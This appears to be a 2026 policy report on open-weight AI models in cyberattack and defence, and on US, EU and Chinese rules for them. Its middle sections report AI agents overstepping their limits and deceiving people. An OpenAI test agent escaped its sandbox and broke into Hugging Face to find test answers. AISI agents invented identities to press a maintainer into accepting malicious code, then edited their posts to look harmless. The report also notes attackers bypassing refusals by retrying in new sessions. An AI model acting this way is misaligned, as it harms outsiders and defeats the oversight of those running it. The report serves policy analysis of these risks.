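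Many attackers don't need the newest weights. The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference that some of these groups use older open models such as DeepSeek's. If the model refuses a request, they start a new session and try again. Lawfare similarly argues that open models are already extremely useful for organising parts of an attack, even if they are worse than closed ones at discovering flaws. Withholding a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos might prevent attacks that depend on unknown flaws, but it would have prevented few of the attacks that the NCSC described, because attackers who exploit known flaws have little need to discover new ones.

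Victims often cannot tell which kind of model attacked them. When Hugging Face disclosed a July break-in on its systems, it suggested that the attacker had used either an open model or a closed one whose safeguards had been bypassed. Both guesses were wrong, because the agent was running on OpenAI's models in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Open weights probably made the autumn attacks cheaper and more numerous, since the NCSC named them as one of two main sources of models. But the published evidence doesn't support any estimate of their share of the attacks.

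### What defenders do with open models

The best-documented defensive use of an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of that break-in. Commey discusses the case, relying mainly on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The company noticed the intruder through the AI it already used to sort security alerts. It then had AI agents read the full record of the intruder's actions, work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. After closed models refused the work, the company used GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

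Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and test a self-hosted model before they need one. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". After the incident, OpenAI gave the company access to models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A closed developer can therefore provide defenders with such models, but Hugging Face received access only after it was attacked.

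Commey suggests an emergency mode for closed models, in which the developer approves known investigators in advance, limits their access to one incident and keeps records for later review. An organisation could also keep a private copy of a capable model on its own machines without anyone publishing the weights. Either arrangement would preserve some control over misuse, but the developer would still decide who gets access.

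Commey also points out that nobody ran the same investigation with another model, so the case doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 contributed. The case is also weak evidence about small organisations, because Hugging Face employs AI specialists and owns suitable hardware. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a company with few chips could do anything similar, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. If so, many businesses could afford the hardware, but they would still need someone who could check the model's conclusions.

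There are far fewer public accounts of open models being used for defence than for attacks. This gap may reflect differences in publicity more than in use, because a bank that analyses its own code on its own machines has little reason to announce it, and no outside company can count its requests to the model.

### When closed models attacked outsiders

Supporters of open weights argue that a model isn't safe just because its developer keeps its weights private. Two incidents from July 2026 support this argument, though neither involved an ordinary customer.

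The first was the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws with their usual safeguards off. The Record reports that the agent being tested escaped its test environment through a flaw in a service for fetching software packages. It identified Hugging Face as a likely place to find the test answers and broke in using stolen credentials and another unknown flaw. Hugging Face described a different route, in which the agent uploaded a dataset that ran malicious code on the company's machines.

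OpenAI's later investigation found that an internal-only research model had carried out most of the attack, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face caught the intruder without knowing whose it was, and OpenAI took responsibility five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

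The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

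The figure of ten in 122 reflects the models and conditions tested, not a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Errors in the instructions led some agents to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had switched off the developers' filters, and had not told them to leave real people alone.

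These incidents show that a closed model can endanger outsiders before any customer uses it, and that someone else may notice before its developer does. They are good reasons for stricter testing and for telling victims quickly, but they don't show that closed models are as dangerous as open ones would be. The agents acted without the usual filters, and anyone who downloads an open model can permanently run it without them. AISI could stop its agents and cut off staff access to the strongest models. If Anthropic had published Mythos 5's weights, many more people could have run similar agents with nobody watching. Publishing the weights would not have prevented either incident, since OpenAI and AISI would still have tested the models.

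### Early access to Mythos

Anthropic began giving early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first members included the internet company Cloudflare, the security company Palo Alto Networks and large financial institutions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Anyone who installed the new version of Firefox benefited.

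Repairs elsewhere were much slower. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit on progress. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without releasing the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging how much protection the programme provided.

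Anthropic later added more members and said it would shift its help from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic hopes that "millions of organizations" will copy the members' methods. Most of those organisations could benefit when a member repaired a product they used, but they did not have the model, Mythos, and so couldn't use it to search their own programs or find mistakes in their network setup. The NCSC's examples of forgotten keys and unprotected connections are setup mistakes, which no repair to Firefox can correct.

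The advantage was also temporary. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that developers regularly introduced models with similar abilities after April. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as the newer Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The selected defenders had about seven months before a comparable open model appeared, and less if attackers got similar abilities another way. Several months were enough for Mozilla to repair a browser that updates itself, but may not have been enough for an organisation that still had to find out which old programs it was running.

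### Why the speed of repair matters

A flaw is dangerous from the time an attacker can find it until its owner installs a repair. Suppose attackers find a flaw at an average rate of r times a day, and its owner takes an average of D days to install the repair. If both happen at random and at steady rates, the chance that an attacker gets there first is rD/(1 + rD).

For example, if attackers take 300 days on average to find the flaw and owners take 30 days to repair it, rD is 0.1 and the attackers win about 9 percent of the time. If AI makes the attackers ten times as fast, rD becomes 1 and they win half the time. Owners would then have to repair the flaw in three days to bring the risk back to 9 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a model that helps defenders find flaws may do little good if repairs take as long as before.

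A trial in the British government shows that defenders can use frontier models to find and fix serious weaknesses when they have the capacity to act. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that nine government organisations searched their systems with these models for a month at a total cost of £13,000, or about £1,400 each. The organisations already had procedures for confirming and repairing what the models found, and they fixed every critical weakness. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. One flaw could have let an outsider trigger automated tasks in the code behind an important public service by posting a specially written comment.

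Attackers can usually automate more of their work than defenders can. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gave two reasons for this in September, as Martin reports. First, an attacker's program can detect whether it has succeeded, because it either gets in or doesn't, while a defender may never know whether a precaution worked. Second, defenders work on live systems. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a faulty repair can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person usually has to approve each change.

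Faster repair therefore has its own risks. Johnson reports that American policymakers were worried in November about outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to repair flaws AI had found. Even so, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to install repairs within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet after OpenAI's models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in December. Disconnecting an old system can protect it even when nobody knows how to repair it.

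The balance may change over time. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears away the brush. If most attacks exploit old weaknesses, defenders should become safer as they fix them, unless programmers add new ones just as quickly. Open models could help defenders with these fixes for years, but attackers can use the models before the fixes are finished. On the evidence from autumn 2026, attackers are probably gaining more for now, mainly because they can act on a model's answers sooner than defenders can.

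### Measurements that would help

To estimate how much open weights add to attacks, investigators would need to record whether each attacker used an open model, resold access to a closed model or something else. Developers of closed models could help by checking their logs for activity that matches a victim's records. If researchers found that attackers readily switched to resellers when they had no suitable open model, a count of attacks that used open models would overstate the harm added by releasing them.

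The most useful figure on defence would be the time from finding a flaw to installing a working repair, recorded separately for large companies, small companies and volunteer projects. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders. Gold Eagle could collect these repair times, but Commey notes that the announcement did not include any.

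Researchers could also run controlled trials, giving similar teams the same attack records and letting some use an open model, some an ordinary closed service and some a closed model with fewer restrictions. Comparing their speed and mistakes would show how much Hugging Face gained from GLM-5.2 and whether trusted access to a closed model would have worked as well.

Finally, researchers would have to compare the damage from attacks with the damage that repairs prevented. Counts of flaws and break-ins can't be compared directly, because most flaws never lead to an attack, while a single break-in can close a hospital. Insurance claims and records of lost working time would give a better idea of the harm. To estimate the protection, researchers could compare similar organisations with and without access to capable models, which would give some indication.

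## What governments have done, and what a restriction could reach

Governments have had to make policy on open weights without such measurements. The United States has so far not restricted publishing model weights. It has twice written rules for closed models and left open ones out.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study AI models whose weights anyone could download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act if models crossed them, possibly by restricting access to the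 weights.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of some closed models. *The open weight paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, the Trump administration encouraged open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power. According to Nextgov, officials considered leading American open models strategically valuable because other countries might adopt them as standards.

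Anthropic's Mythos made the administration more cautious. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order does not create mandatory licensing. Its tests cover hacking but not biology, and it does not distinguish between open and closed models.

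Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power anyway, telling Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Center for American Progress argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing regime in practice. The same order would have done little to restrict an open model, because American export rules generally don't cover published technology.

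On 4 August officials showed AI companies the finished testing framework, which the White House did not publish. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. According to the article, nothing in the framework restricts open models after release.

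### The exemption for open models

On the day of that meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He called open source vital to start-ups that might otherwise lack access to advanced systems. He also said that a traditional regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours, Nextgov reported.

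The exemption fits Cairncross's aim because it spares American open developers a review. Tech Brew suggests that officials mainly wanted more American companies to compete with China's open models. They may also have thought a review pointless when anyone can remove a model's safeguards.

The point about safeguards is a weak reason for an exemption. The order's tests measure how well a model can hack, and a developer can run them on a version that doesn't refuse requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A review before release is also more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw the weights if later tests go badly.

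MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption for open-weight models, officials could review Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta could still withdraw, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta couldn't withdraw once the weights were published.

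People also disagree about who gains commercially from the exemption. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that some expected it to help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obligations. But some open developers feared that customers would prefer closed models with government approval. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian said the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

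Officials began to reconsider almost immediately. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that open models might be added later. By 13 August, WIRED had reported that open models would be included once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026).

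The White House does not appear to have announced by early December whether it made this change. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that asked the White House in September to publish the framework. A government technology strategy dated August listed 15 critical areas without mentioning open weights, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, although officials still owed a more detailed AI plan. American open developers therefore have no published rule on whether to offer a model for testing.

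### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates open models more lightly unless they are very powerful. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still summarise their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

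This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

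Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only a little over half the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the model roughly matched GPT-5.2 on tests relevant to weapons. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹)). Moonshot trained the much older Kimi K2 on nearly that many, so K3.1 Pro has probably crossed it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

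China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3's weights were public by then, so they would presumably be exempt. A new model is not public until its developer releases it, so Beijing may be able to review the most capable ones before release. That would fit the tiered system Cheung and Wang expect.

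### Where an American rule could act

The best open models are Chinese, which limits what any American rule can achieve. The table lists five places where one could act.

| Rule applies to | Possible effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Testing American models or stopping their release | Foreign developers |
| Download sites | Removing files from American sites | Foreign sites and existing copies |
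| Cloud providers | Monitoring or refusing hosted use | Foreign clouds and private hardware |
| Government purchasing | Keeping foreign models out of official systems | Private users, including attackers |
| Businesses using foreign models | Less commercial dependence | Criminals and users abroad |

A foreign developer may cooperate with testing. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, but they could not have delayed the release. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot planned to publish the weights only 12 days after offering the model as a service, less than half the 30 days in the American order.

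A compulsory rule for American developers might also face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the government required licences to publish strong encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, several federal judges agreed that source code was protected speech, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000. Courts have not settled whether weights, which people cannot read, deserve the same protection.

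**Download sites.** MacCarthy argues that a ban could work because most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on American clouds, and both are subject to American law. He compares it to gun control, which he says improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is flawed because a smuggler has to supply each gun separately, while one copy of a model can supply everyone. K3.1 Pro is 5.6 terabytes, which would take about 12 hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and Alibaba's download site, ModelScope, is outside American control.

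A ban that removed weights from the best-known sites might still deter the opportunists in Commey's model, but it would hardly delay a state or an organised criminal group.

**Cloud providers.** A government could reach most users of the largest models by regulating the cloud providers they rent from. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios.

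No host can be sure that a model has no hidden trigger, so strict liability might make American hosts abandon Chinese models. Some customers would then lose a safer way to use them. Airbnb, for example, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keeps its data separate.

The government can also restrict the supply of chips. A November rule limits sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Like other limits on chips, the rule would hardly affect a hacking team.

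**Government purchasing.** Two proposals would keep Chinese models out of government systems. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

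These rules are easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks them. The Senate's version also covers models substantially derived from a banned one, including by distillation. Inspectors might recognise a fine-tuned copy of Qwen from its weights, but they would struggle to prove that an American model was trained on Qwen's outputs, so they would have to rely on the supplier's records.

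**Businesses.** The lightest proposal would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post on 18 November, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Customers would learn what they are using, but not whether a company runs the model safely.

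Officials have also considered putting more Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The list is poorly suited to stopping downloads of those companies' models. Z.ai was already on it when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

Just Security points out that export controls on American open models would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights. It also points out that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

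### The security case against Chinese models

The most detailed case for restrictions comes from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China. The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models could be worse, because companies can rename and adapt them until nobody knows where they are.

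The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace. Replacing a model may be much cheaper than replacing tower equipment, though, because it requires no physical work. OpenRouter's customers have often changed models within months. The chairmen say a replacement can take months of work, which is plausible for a company that has fine-tuned a model and built products around it. The report recommends listing the models inside each product, which would help with tracing and cost less than a ban.

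The chairmen also worry about hidden behaviour and hacking. Removing Chinese models from a power company would reduce the danger from planted triggers, although American models can have them too. It would not stop attackers from using the same weights against that company. The House Homeland Security Committee cites hacks of South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a DeepSeek model. A ban on American businesses using DeepSeek would not have protected those banks.

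The committees' recommendations are narrower than their warnings. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to build American alternatives. They also found that the United States lacks an open model that competes on price and performance. Until it has one, a wider ban would raise costs for American companies and invite the retaliation that Brookings expects.

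### Alternatives to a ban

One alternative is staged release, which Z.ai tried with GLM-5.3, but a short delay would achieve little by itself. Commey's formula, with his baseline rate for attackers, gives a defender who needs three months on average about a 27 percent chance of benefiting from a 30-day head start, compared with 74 percent for six months. To make staged release work, a government would have to ask for a longer delay or help defenders finish sooner.

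Governments can also pay for domestic open models. The House chairmen asked President Trump to give American open developers access to federal computing and to tell agencies to use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The July letter's signatories had made a similar request for computing power. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the 10,000 chips that Lambert proposed for an open laboratory would cost about $175 million a year. Staff and data would add to that, but the total could still be much less than the $5 billion that Congress spent on removing Chinese telephone equipment.

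Nvidia has already invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released its first open model, Beam, in October, according to Zhou. American open models could give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones without a ban. But if an American open model became much better at hacking than Kimi, attackers would use it too. The government could reduce that risk by making its support conditional on testing and by asking developers not to release models far more capable than those people can already download.

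Rules would have fewer gaps if China enforced similar ones. MacCarthy wants the United States to make safety testing a condition of selling any model in its market, which would give American negotiators something to offer. China's draft export controls might give Beijing the legal power to hold back a model that failed a test, and so to keep its side of an agreement. Beijing would still have to decide that the shared danger outweighed the advantages of release.

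Better defences help no matter which model an attacker uses. The June order directed officials to give hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools, and to set up the clearing house that became Gold Eagle. It set 30-day deadlines for most of its work on defence but provided no new money, and directed officials to look for funds in existing grant programmes. For biology, the AI Action Plan called for federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.
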